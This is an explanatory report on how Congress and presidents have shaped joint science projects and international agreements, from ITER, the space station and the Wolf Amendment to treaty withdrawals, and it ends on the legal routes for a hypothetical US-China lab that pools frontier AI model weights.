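George W. Bush rejoined the ITER negotiations in January 2003 without needing a vote in Congress. By then the partners had redesigned the reactor to cost roughly half as much. Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003) gives much of the credit for the return to Ray Orbach, the head of the Energy Department's science office, who had pushed the administration to rejoin.

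In 2005 Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, got the House to bar any agreement committing American money to ITER before March 2006. He supported the project but expected the American share to exceed $1 billion, and he wanted a consensus on where the money would come from "before we commit a dime". House and Senate negotiators dropped his provision.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 took a similar approach. It authorised the energy secretary to negotiate an agreement, which makes the result a congressional-executive agreement. But he could not spend federal money on building ITER until 120 days after sending Congress the finished agreement (U.S. Code, 2014). He also had to report on the project's management and its cost to the United States, and explain how to pay for it without taking money from other science programmes. Congress did not have to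 approve the agreement, but the waiting period gave opponents time to attack ITER's funding.

The United States, the European Union, Russia, China, Japan, India and South Korea signed the ITER agreement in November 2006, and it entered into force in October 2007. Two months later Congress withheld most of the American contribution for fiscal year 2008.

Bush had asked for $160 million for ITER in fiscal 2008, up from $60 million the year before. Congress provided $10.7 million for research and nothing for building the American parts of the reactor. It also barred the Energy Department from making up the difference with money from other fusion work. A supplementary law added about $15 million the next summer.

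Bush had brought the United States back into ITER, but he helped cause the cut by threatening to veto any budget above his overall limit. Negotiators cut several science programmes to stay within that limit, so ITER's opponents did not have to win an argument about the project. The United States stayed in ITER because the agreement did not let members withdraw in the first ten years, but it fell behind on its contribution.

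ITER's funding remained uncertain for years. The Senate's energy spending bills for 2015 and 2016 included no money for the project, which survived because the House wanted to keep funding it. For 2018, Congress provided $122 million instead of the planned $63 million, according to Digital Journal.

These disputes were mostly about cost and management, and seem to have had little to do with Russian and Chinese membership. Fusion power has no quick military benefit, and most of the American contribution is equipment built by American companies and laboratories. Members of Congress could therefore see ITER as domestic spending as well as help for foreign partners.

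### The space station's narrow escape

Reagan proposed a space station in 1984, and Europe, Japan and Canada joined as partners. By June 1993 Congress had provided about $9 billion, but no part of the station was in orbit. Tim Roemer, an Indiana Democrat, tried to remove the station from a bill authorising another $12.7 billion over seven years. On 23 June his amendment failed by 215 to 216.

House members attributed the one-vote margin to pressure to cut the budget and to more than a hundred new colleagues who had never voted on the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). The next day the House voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Congress cancelled it that October after spending about $2 billion.

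The authorisation vote did not settle the station's funding, so Roemer tried again five days later on the spending bill and lost by 24 votes.

On 2 September 1993 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to plan a joint station, and in December the partners formally invited Russia to join the project. Bill Clinton's administration also had foreign policy reasons for the plan. It wanted Russia to restrict a sale of rocket technology to India, and it wanted to give Russian rocket engineers peaceful work.

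The table shows the main attempts to end the station.

| Date | Chamber | Type of bill | Votes to end it | Votes to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1993 | House | Authorisation | 215 | 216 |
| 28 June 1993 | House | Spending | 196 | 220 |
| September 1993 | Senate | Spending | 40 | 59 |
| 29 June 1994 | House | Spending | 155 | 278 |
| 24 April 1997 | House | Authorisation | 112 | 305 |
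| July 1998 | House | Spending | 109 | 323 |

Opposition to the space station in the House fell by 41 votes in the year Russia joined. AIP (1994) names the agreement with Russia as a key reason for the larger margin, along with the station's redesign, cost-cutting and an intensive effort by the White House and NASA. Russian participation probably won votes because it gave members who cared little about space a foreign policy reason to support the station.

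It is hard to say how many votes the station gained from Russia's involvement. In June 1993, before that involvement began, the station's margin grew from one vote to 24 in five days after NASA's administrator and others lobbied members by telephone. The large majorities of 1997 and 1998 came after the 1994 election had replaced many members and the partners had begun building hardware.

By 1998 Russia had also become a liability, because its government was short of money and late in delivering a module that would house the crew. After his defeat that July, Roemer told Government Executive that the station's supporters would have to explain "a partner who has to accept a $22 billion IMF bailout package". He thought the evidence in his favour was growing, but he had just won three fewer votes than in 1997.

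### Limits on payments to Russia

Fifteen governments signed the station's intergovernmental agreement on 29 January 1998. Some partners treated it as a treaty and sent it to their parliaments, but for the United States it was an executive agreement. Congress had been paying for the station since the mid-1980s but never had to vote on the agreement.

The agreement makes each partner's financial obligations subject to its own funding procedures and "the availability of appropriated funds." If Congress had refused to pay, the other partners would have had little legal ground for complaint, because each government had promised only to do its best to get the money.

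Congress next restricted the payments to Russia. Members suspected that Russian companies and institutes, some of them controlled by the Russian space agency, were helping Iran with missiles. The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 passed the Senate by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 0, and Clinton signed it in March. It barred NASA and other US agencies from making "extraordinary payments" in connection with the station to the Russian space agency or organisations under its control. The ban covered new purchases and payments for work that Russia had already promised to do at its own expense. Existing contracts could continue, and the act made an exception for emergencies that threatened the crew.

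To lift the ban, the president had to determine that Russia opposed the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to Iran and was making a sustained effort to prevent it. He also had to find that Russia's space agency and its organisations had made no such transfers to Iran in the past year. Like the certifications Congress had required for nuclear exports to China, these conditions made the president vouch for a foreign government's conduct.

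The ban became difficult to keep after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, because American crews then depended on Russian Soyuz capsules. Russia was obliged to carry them for free only until 2006. In November 2005 Congress amended the act to let NASA pay for the flights, and it later extended the exception. From the shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Soyuz, so enforcing the original ban would have cut off their access to a station that the United States had largely paid for.

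### The Wolf Amendment

China has never been a partner in the station and has built its own. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, wanted to prevent cooperation with China. In April 2011 he added a rider to the law that funded the government for the rest of the year, and Barack Obama signed the law to avoid a shutdown.

The Wolf Amendment bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using their appropriations to plan or carry out any policy, programme or contract to work "bilaterally in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company", unless a later law specifically authorises it. NASA also may not spend money hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

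The original text had no other exception. Congress added one in the next year's spending law and has since tightened it. Under the version for fiscal 2026, NASA or OSTP can go ahead with an activity if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the activity:

- poses "no risk" of transferring technology, data or other information with security or economic implications to China or a Chinese-owned company;
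- will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

The agency must send the certification to the FBI and both appropriations committees at least 30 days ahead, with the agenda, participants, place and date. The committees don't have to approve it, but an agency that displeases them risks cuts to its next budget. A scientific exchange can pass the "no risk" test, but joint development of an advanced technology could rarely do so, because the partners have to share technical information.

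The ban covers only two agencies and only bilateral work with China. NASA staff can attend a conference with scientists from China and other countries. The Energy Department can work with China on ITER because the amendment does not apply to that department.

### The clash with the president's power over diplomacy

OSTP tested the ban within a month. Between 6 and 10 May 2011, its director, John Holdren, met Chinese officials in Washington to discuss subjects including China's rules on technology and climate science, and hosted a dinner for them. The office put the cost at about $3,500.

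The Justice Department told OSTP that most of this was lawful. Its formal opinion, *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011), argued that the Constitution gives the president exclusive control over diplomacy, including who speaks for the United States and about what. It concluded that Congress cannot use its spending power to take away a power it could not take away directly. Holdren could therefore meet Chinese officials, negotiate agreements with them and pay for interpreters, travel and small gifts, despite the rider.

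GAO disagreed about the spending. In *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, Armstrong (2011) told a House subcommittee that GAO had found OSTP in violation of both the rider and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has made available for a purpose. GAO took no position on whether the rider was constitutional, because it applies laws as written until a court rules against them.

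Holdren told the same hearing that the Justice Department's opinion was "binding on me", according to The Washington Times (2011). Wolf asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren to account, but the department had already told Holdren he was within his rights. No court ruled on the dispute. Wolf could respond more effectively through OSTP's budget, which Congress cut by about a third for fiscal 2012, to $4.5 million.

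The Justice Department's argument is strongest on meetings and negotiations. A president can hardly conduct foreign policy if Congress decides which of his advisers may talk to a foreign minister. But the department advises the president, so its opinions tend to favour his powers. In 2018, under Donald Trump, it took the same general view of restrictions concerning the Palestine Liberation Organization's office in Washington (Justice Department (2018)).

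Even by the department's own account, the president's power does not extend to running a joint project. The 2011 opinion accepted that Congress may restrict work under an agreement the president has already negotiated, unless that work is itself diplomatic. Its example was a conference with American businesses on meeting energy efficiency targets agreed with China, which Congress could refuse to fund. Congress could probably also restrict joint research or the construction of shared equipment. The opinion also assumed that Congress had given OSTP money for such activities. A president could therefore negotiate a joint project with China despite a rider, but would still need Congress to fund it.

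### The Wolf Amendment in practice

NASA has at times applied the amendment more strictly than its author, Wolf, wanted. In 2013 it turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets outside the solar system. Wolf objected that his amendment did not cover meetings of many countries, and NASA then let the scientists apply.

NASA also applies the restriction to researchers who receive its grants. Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China* tells staff they may not use a NASA award to work bilaterally with Chinese universities or their employees, share NASA-funded data with them directly, or publish joint papers with them. A university that breaks the rules can lose its award, and the government can bar it from future ones.

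NASA has used the exception for narrow purposes that did not involve building anything jointly. It exchanged information with China about a lunar landing in 2019 and about spacecraft orbiting Mars in 2021. In 2023 it cleared American researchers to apply for rock samples that a Chinese probe had brought back from the Moon.

NASA tightened its rules in September 2025 by barring Chinese citizens with American visas from its facilities and networks. The Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) still called for stricter enforcement of the Wolf Amendment. Others want Congress to reconsider the amendment, and Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes officials arguing over whether to repeal it almost 15 years after it became law.

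In 2026 the Trump administration tried to go further without Congress. The White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule that would ban using federal grants for any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with certain foreign countries and organisations (Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026)). The Washington Post reported that the rule would effectively extend the Wolf Amendment to all federal agencies, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The rule would also cover multilateral work, which the Wolf Amendment leaves alone.

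The rule would also give political appointees more control over grants, and scientists and universities objected strongly. Congress blocked it until 11 December through a rider in the stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September. The law passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Most members probably voted for it mainly to keep the government open.

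The same stopgap keeps the Wolf Amendment in force by continuing the conditions of the 2026 spending laws. Congress has been renewing the Wolf Amendment for 15 years, but the block on the grant rule may lapse after 11 December. As of early December, none of the proposed funding bills blocked the rule, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, so the administration could put it into effect once the stopgap expired.

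## How long treaties and executive agreements last

A joint project that survives every yearly vote in Congress can still end when a new president takes office. A foreign government relying on an American promise therefore has to judge whether the next president could legally withdraw, what consequences he would face, and how often presidents withdraw. A president can legally withdraw from almost any agreement on his own. Treaties last longer on average than executive agreements, but the Senate's consent may not be the reason.

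### The president's power to withdraw

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how the practice changed. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by passing a law. For most of the next century, presidents usually ended treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate. In 1899 William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without such approval. Over the twentieth century it became normal for presidents to end treaties on their own, and Congress seldom objected.

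Defenders of the president's power to withdraw from treaties compare it to the power to fire a cabinet secretary, whom the Senate has to confirm but the president can dismiss alone. Critics reply that the Constitution makes treaties "supreme Law of the Land" alongside statutes, which a president cannot repeal, so ending a treaty should require at least the Senate's consent. The comparison with statutes is imperfect, because Congress can pass a law over a president's veto but cannot make a treaty without the president. Most scholars think a president may withdraw alone if the treaty allows it and Congress has not forbidden it.

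The matter came before the Supreme Court in 1979, in *Goldwater v. Carter*. Jimmy Carter had recognised the government in Beijing and given notice that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington, the trial judge ruled that the Senate had to take part in ending a treaty. An appeals court reversed him, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right.

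Four justices considered withdrawal a political question. Lewis Powell cast the fifth vote for dismissal, but on the narrower ground that Congress had taken no formal action against Carter. If it had, he wrote, "it would be the duty of this Court to resolve the issue."

Congress has since passed two laws that could produce such a case. In 2019 it required 120 days' notice before a president withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Donald Trump ignored the requirement in 2020. The Justice Department then argued that only the president has the power to withdraw from treaties, so Congress cannot limit it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch had apparently never made such a broad claim in public. Congress took no formal action in response.

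The other law, passed in December 2023, covers NATO. Under the U.S. Code, the president may not "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the alliance's founding treaty unless two thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act. The law also forbids spending money on withdrawal without that approval and requires 180 days' notice to the two foreign affairs committees. The Congressional Research Service found that no other statute bars a president from leaving a treaty on his own.

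In the spring of 2026 Trump threatened to leave NATO because its members had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Sponsored Law Now Blocking Trump From Exiting NATO* (2026) pointed out that Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, had sponsored the ban on withdrawing when he was a senator.

If a president defied the law, a court would be more likely to hear the case than in 1979, because Congress has now taken the formal action that Powell found missing. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2012, in a dispute over passports, that judges can decide whether a statute unlawfully limits the president's power over foreign affairs.

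The harder problem would be finding someone with standing to sue, because a plaintiff must show a specific personal injury. Individual members of Congress usually fail this test because the injury is to Congress as a whole. The Senate's first version of the NATO law included a way to authorise a suit on behalf of either house, but negotiators removed it. Either house could still vote to sue, but might not if the president's party controls it. A company that relied on the simpler export or purchasing rules for NATO countries might also have standing.

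Political commitments and most executive agreements have no comparable protection. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the Obama and Trump administrations both treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, so Trump had no binding agreement to withdraw from. He left the deal without asking Congress. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an article in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, argues that Congress should have a role in decisions to leave even this kind of deal.

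### Laws that remain after a president leaves

A president who ends an agreement cannot repeal the laws that Congress passed to carry it out. Hathaway (2008) argues in *Treaties' End* that this makes congressional-executive agreements more dependable than treaties. Suppose Congress approves a trade agreement in a law that also lowers tariffs. A later president can end the international obligation by notifying the other countries that the United States is leaving. But the law stays in force until Congress changes it, and the president has to carry out whatever it still requires.

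Many treaties, by contrast, need a separate law before American courts will enforce them. The president may then have to win 67 votes in the Senate and a majority in both houses. If Congress does not pass that law after ratification, the United States has made a promise it cannot keep. Hathaway thinks the Supreme Court made this problem worse in 2008, when it ruled that courts could not enforce certain treaty obligations because Congress had not passed a law to carry them out.

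Hathaway also believes Congress has a stronger claim to control withdrawal from an agreement it approved by statute than from a treaty. The approving law can set conditions for leaving or forbid it. A reply, *Do Congressional-Executive Agreements Establish More Reliable Commitments Than Treaties?* (Opinio Juris, 2008), found no meaningful difference between the two forms on this point. Hathaway accepts that the Senate may be able to restrict withdrawal when it consents to a treaty. The NATO law shows that Congress can also try to protect a treaty by statute decades after the Senate approved it.

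Her argument works best for agreements that Congress approves one at a time, because the approving law can spell out what the United States must do. But most congressional-executive agreements rest on much broader laws. If a president cancels an aid agreement made under the Foreign Assistance Act, the act survives, but it does not oblige him to give the other country anything. A treaty can have the same protection if Congress passes detailed laws to carry it out. For example, leaving NATO would not repeal the statutes on export controls, purchasing and visas that refer to it.

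### How long agreements have stayed in force

Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) tests whether treaties are weaker than executive agreements. It covers 7,966 treaties and executive agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko took them from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list, and recorded when each one dropped off it.

He then used survival analysis, a method from medicine, to estimate how likely an agreement of a given age was to end in the next year. The method includes agreements that had not ended when the data stopped. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements. The difference remained after he allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president in office and whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress.

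Nyarko attributes this to the political effort needed to get a treaty through the Senate. A president who does not expect to keep a promise will not spend months collecting 67 votes for it, so the treaties that pass tend to be serious commitments. If presidents gave up treaties, they would lose a way of showing other governments that they intend to keep their promises.

He was building on the work of the political scientist Lisa Martin, who in *The President and International Commitments* (2003) described treaties as costly signals of an intention to comply and predicted that presidents would use them for the most valuable agreements. She tested this on 4,953 American agreements from 1980 to 1999, measuring value by the size and wealth of the partner's economy and by whether more than two countries took part. These measures predicted the choice between a treaty and an executive agreement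 better than the president's support in the Senate did.

A later paper, Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, discusses two ways a leader can show he is serious. One is "sinking costs", meaning that he takes on a burden up front, and the other is "tying hands", meaning that he makes it more damaging to himself to back out later. Winning the Senate's consent mainly sinks costs. It is good evidence about the president who did the work, but his successor made no such effort and may have campaigned against the agreement, which makes the signal less useful to a foreign government.

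The comparison also has a selection problem, because presidents and senators choose the form of an agreement and may use treaties for commitments they already expect to last. A military alliance would probably outlast a three-year aid programme whatever form each took. Nyarko controls for subject, which helps, but two agreements on the same subject can still have different purposes.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, raises the related objection that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Koremenos had drawn 234 agreements at random from the United Nations' treaty collection, 76 of them involving the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end date. They were also more likely to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as crop prices, where a short agreement makes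 sense.

Her example is food sales to Taiwan. The United States made four such agreements between 1957 and 1967, changing the crops and amounts each time. Each agreement was a short commitment, but the two governments cooperated for a decade. Nyarko's data include many agreements like these, and each one that expired on schedule makes executive agreements look less durable.

He has a partial defence, because a government may insist on a short term when it doubts that the other will keep its word. That probably explains some end dates, but it seems a poor explanation for those in agreements to sell surplus cotton.

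Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the State Department's list does not give the reason an agreement ended. The United States or the other country may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. An agreement can also stay on the list for years after everyone has stopped observing it.

The 1955 Treaty of Amity with Iran illustrates the last problem. By Nyarko's measure it was one of the more durable American commitments. It promised "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship", but it remained in force through the 1979 revolution, the hostage crisis and decades of American sanctions.

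Swaine also doubts that presidents use the treaty form to reassure foreign governments. In the cases scholars usually cite, he finds that the pressure for a treaty often came from Washington. American senators, not the Soviet Union or Russia, insisted that two major nuclear arms agreements be treaties. Senators have more reason to demand a vote on an agreement they expect to matter for decades, which would make treaties look durable even if the vote did nothing to help them last.

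Nyarko has probably shown that treaties and executive agreements cover different kinds of commitment. His data cannot show that sending a particular agreement to the Senate would make it last longer. They also cannot show how often new presidents have withdrawn from their predecessors' agreements, for which the individual withdrawals are better evidence.

### The Iran deal

Trump had promised during the 2016 campaign to abandon or renegotiate the nuclear deal with Iran. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving it, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. He could restore the sanctions without a vote in Congress, by ending Obama's waivers and issuing an executive order. Companies got 90 or 180 days to wind down their business with Iran, and all the sanctions were back by 5 November.

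The other governments stayed in the deal, and the European Union tried to protect companies that traded with Iran. Large companies, including the French oil firm Total, left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to American banks. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, compared with the 3.67 percent the deal allowed. Joe Biden tried to bring the United States and Iran back into the deal, but the talks broke down in 2022.

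Leaving the Iran nuclear deal did Trump little political harm at home. Every Republican senator had opposed the deal in 2015, and restoring the sanctions required no money from Congress. The withdrawal did more harm later, when the United States faced an Iran with a much bigger stock of enriched uranium and no agreed limit on it.

The United States also lost influence over the United Nations sanctions. In July 2015 the Security Council had endorsed the deal and agreed to lift its sanctions. The resolution let any participant in the deal complain that another was seriously breaking it. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

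Trump tried to use this mechanism in August 2020. The attempt failed after thirteen of the council's other 14 members objected that the United States had given up the right when it left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, made the complaint on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 26 September the council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months. The sanctions returned the next day, three weeks before the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October, although Russia and China called the move illegal.

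Iran had therefore lost relief from both American and UN sanctions within ten years of receiving it. One president decided to restore the American sanctions, and the UN sanctions returned because the rules required a vote in favor of keeping them lifted and nobody could get enough support for one.

### The Paris Agreement

The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Obama joined in 2016 without asking the Senate for consent. His lawyers treated the agreement as an extension of the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved as a treaty, and his negotiators made sure its emissions targets were not legally binding. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Withdraw from the Paris Agreement?* (2016), four days before Trump won the presidential election.

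Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but countries could not give notice in the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year. His withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the next election. Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again within a month. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. By then only the one-year notice applied, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

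The agreement's exit clause delayed Trump's withdrawal more than Congress did. If he could have withdrawn immediately in 2017, the United States would have been outside the agreement for most of his first term instead of only its last eleven weeks.

Because Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without the Senate's approval, Biden could rejoin it the same way. If Democrats and Republicans keep alternating in power, the ease of rejoining such an agreement can partly make up for the ease of leaving it. Other governments still could not count on American climate policy lasting more than four years at a time.

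In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of the 1992 climate convention, as he had done with the Paris Agreement, even though the Senate had approved the convention.

### Three arms control treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was the most important treaty a president has left in recent decades. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2 in 1972. George W. Bush wanted to build missile defences that it banned, so he gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001.

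Thirty-two members of the House sued over the withdrawal, but a judge dismissed the suit in 2002, partly because the members had suffered no personal injury. Wachtel notes that the judge also relied on *Goldwater v. Carter*. A non-binding resolution condemning the withdrawal failed too. Russia responded to the withdrawal by abandoning the START II arms treaty, but it went ahead with a new treaty on nuclear cuts that it had signed with Bush a few weeks earlier.

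The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it by 93 to 5 in 1988. The United States had accused Russia of breaking it since 2014, and the other NATO members came to agree. Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect in August 2019. This case is weaker evidence than the others about American reliability, because few governments would stay in a treaty they believed the other side was breaking.

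The Trump administration announced the end of two more ratified treaties that month, according to *Rejoining Treaties*, an article in the Virginia Law Review. One was the Treaty of Amity with Iran, and the other let the International Court of Justice hear disputes over the treatment of diplomats. Trump therefore ended both a political commitment to Iran and a ratified treaty with Iran in a single year. The main practical difference was that the treaty required a year's notice.

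Trump gave notice in May 2020 that the US would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left that November, less than three weeks after he lost the election. Biden had criticised the decision but did not rejoin. The air force had meanwhile retired the two aircraft it used for the treaty's flights, and Russia then also left.

| Agreement | Form | In force for the United States | Notice required |
|---|---|---|---|
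| Taiwan defence treaty | Article II treaty | 1955 to 1980 | One year |
| Treaty of Amity with Iran | Article II treaty | 1957 to 2019 | One year |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Article II treaty | 1972 to 2002 | Six months |
| INF Treaty | Article II treaty | 1988 to 2019 | Six months |
| Open Skies Treaty | Article II treaty | 2002 to 2020 | Six months |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | 2016 to 2018 | None |
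| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | 2016 to 2020, 2021 to 2026 | One year, after an initial three years |

The treaties in the table lasted much longer than the executive agreements, which fits Nyarko's finding. But the table includes only agreements that presidents chose to leave, so it cannot show how long a typical treaty or executive agreement lasts. It is better evidence of the legal obstacles to leaving. To leave each treaty, the president needed only to send written notice and wait. The Senate approved the missile treaties by votes of 88 to 2 and 93 to 5, but three decades later presidents who thought the treaties no longer served the country withdrew from them.

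### The science agreement with China

One of the longest-running American agreements with a rival never had a Senate vote. Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed an executive agreement on science and technology in January 1979, the month their countries established diplomatic relations. It set general terms for cooperation and left agencies to arrange projects in fields from physics to public health. The two governments usually renewed it every five years. It stayed in force after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Trump's first administration renewed it in 2018, the year he withdrew from the Iran deal.

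By August 2023, when the US-China science and technology agreement was next due to expire, many House Republicans wanted Biden to let it end. They argued that China had used joint research to strengthen its military. Biden extended the agreement twice, for six months each time, while his officials negotiated. It lapsed in August 2024 without a replacement. On 13 December 2024, five weeks after Trump won the election, the two governments signed a five-year extension.

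The new terms cover only basic research and leave out "critical and emerging technologies", a category that in American policy includes AI. They also add protections for researchers and rules on sharing data.

The agreement is a clear exception to the idea that only Senate consent makes a commitment last. Its short terms may even have helped it last, because each renewal let the two governments drop what no longer suited them. Koremenos similarly argues that a series of international coffee agreements lasted because members could renegotiate their export shares every few years.

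The agreement also lasted because it required little of either government. Neither had to fund a particular project or give up a weapon, so a president had little to gain by leaving. When relations became more hostile, the agreement survived by excluding the technologies that mattered most. Its 47 years are poor evidence that a more ambitious agreement with China could last as long without stronger support in Congress.

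### What else makes an agreement last

Senate consent guarantees that an agreement starts with wide support. Neither party has held 67 seats in the Senate since the 1960s, so a contested treaty needs votes from both parties. The Iran deal never had that support, and the next Republican president abandoned it.

An agreement can have broad support in the Senate without being a treaty. The law approving nuclear cooperation with India passed the Senate easily, and the agreement has remained in force under every president since. Support can also fade. By 2001, most Republicans regarded the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a relic of the Cold War.

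Laws that carry out an agreement help it last when people come to rely on them. Trump threatened for more than a year to leave NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, but he stayed until he had negotiated a replacement and Congress had approved it. The law was not the only restraint, because farmers and manufacturers who would have lost sales also opposed leaving. In the Iran deal, existing laws made it easier to leave. Congress had left the sanctions statutes in place, and they applied again as soon as the waivers ended.

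Money already spent can also hold partners together, though it should matter only if leaving would waste it. While American astronauts depended on Russian capsules, breaking with Russia would have meant abandoning a working space station. The United States had far less to lose by leaving the Open Skies Treaty, since the air force had to retire just two old aircraft.

Some benefits cannot be taken back. A later president can stop licensing nuclear exports to China but cannot recover the reactor design that Westinghouse has already transferred. This protects the recipient but weakens the American position, because a country that already has the technology it wanted has less reason to keep its own promises.

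Which side delivers first therefore matters a great deal. Under the 2015 deal, Iran had to give up most of its enriched uranium before it got sanctions relief. When Trump left the deal, Iran needed years to rebuild its stockpile, while American officials needed only 180 days to restore the sanctions.

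## The routes open to an agreement to pool frontier AI

The United States has never agreed to pool frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) with a rival. This section applies current law to a hypothetical agreement, so some of it is a judgement about what officials and courts would do.

Suppose that the United States and China set up a joint laboratory with one site in each country. Under the agreement:

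- companies in both countries hand over the weights of their best models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which anyone needs to run it;
- researchers from both countries work at both sites;
- American companies supply the chips;
- both governments pay for the laboratory every year;
- each government stops everyone else on its territory, including its own armed forces, from training models above an agreed size.

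### What Trump and Xi have agreed on AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI but did not agree to share any. At the September summit they set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments confirmed the channel, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

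Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to build a channel for risk warnings and compare standards for testing models (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

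None of this needed a vote in Congress. The closest precedent for the incident channel is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the United States also agreed to without Senate approval.

A joint laboratory would go far beyond these talks, and the administration has given no sign of wanting one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Asia Times (2026) reported that protecting intellectual property, which is close to the opposite of sharing it, was expected to be high on the September agenda. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Fudan University (2026),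 in Shanghai, however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising after the Beijing summit.

### Model weights and know-how

The most valuable thing the American side could contribute to the laboratory would be model weights, yet current law protects them less firmly than chips. The Biden administration created the first export control on weights in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. American and allied companies could send controlled weights to many countries without a licence, but not to countries under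 an American arms embargo, such as China (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm).

The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and the official in charge of export controls told his staff not to enforce it (Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). In February 2026 the department sent a related final rule to the White House for review, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations but unenforced in mid-2026.

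A company that gave model weights to the joint laboratory would therefore run some legal risk, because a later administration could try to enforce the rule against the transfer. The company could reply that it had relied on the government's announcement, but a formal licence would remove the doubt. The Commerce Department could issue one without asking Congress, and the AI Overwatch Act would not change this because it covers only hardware.

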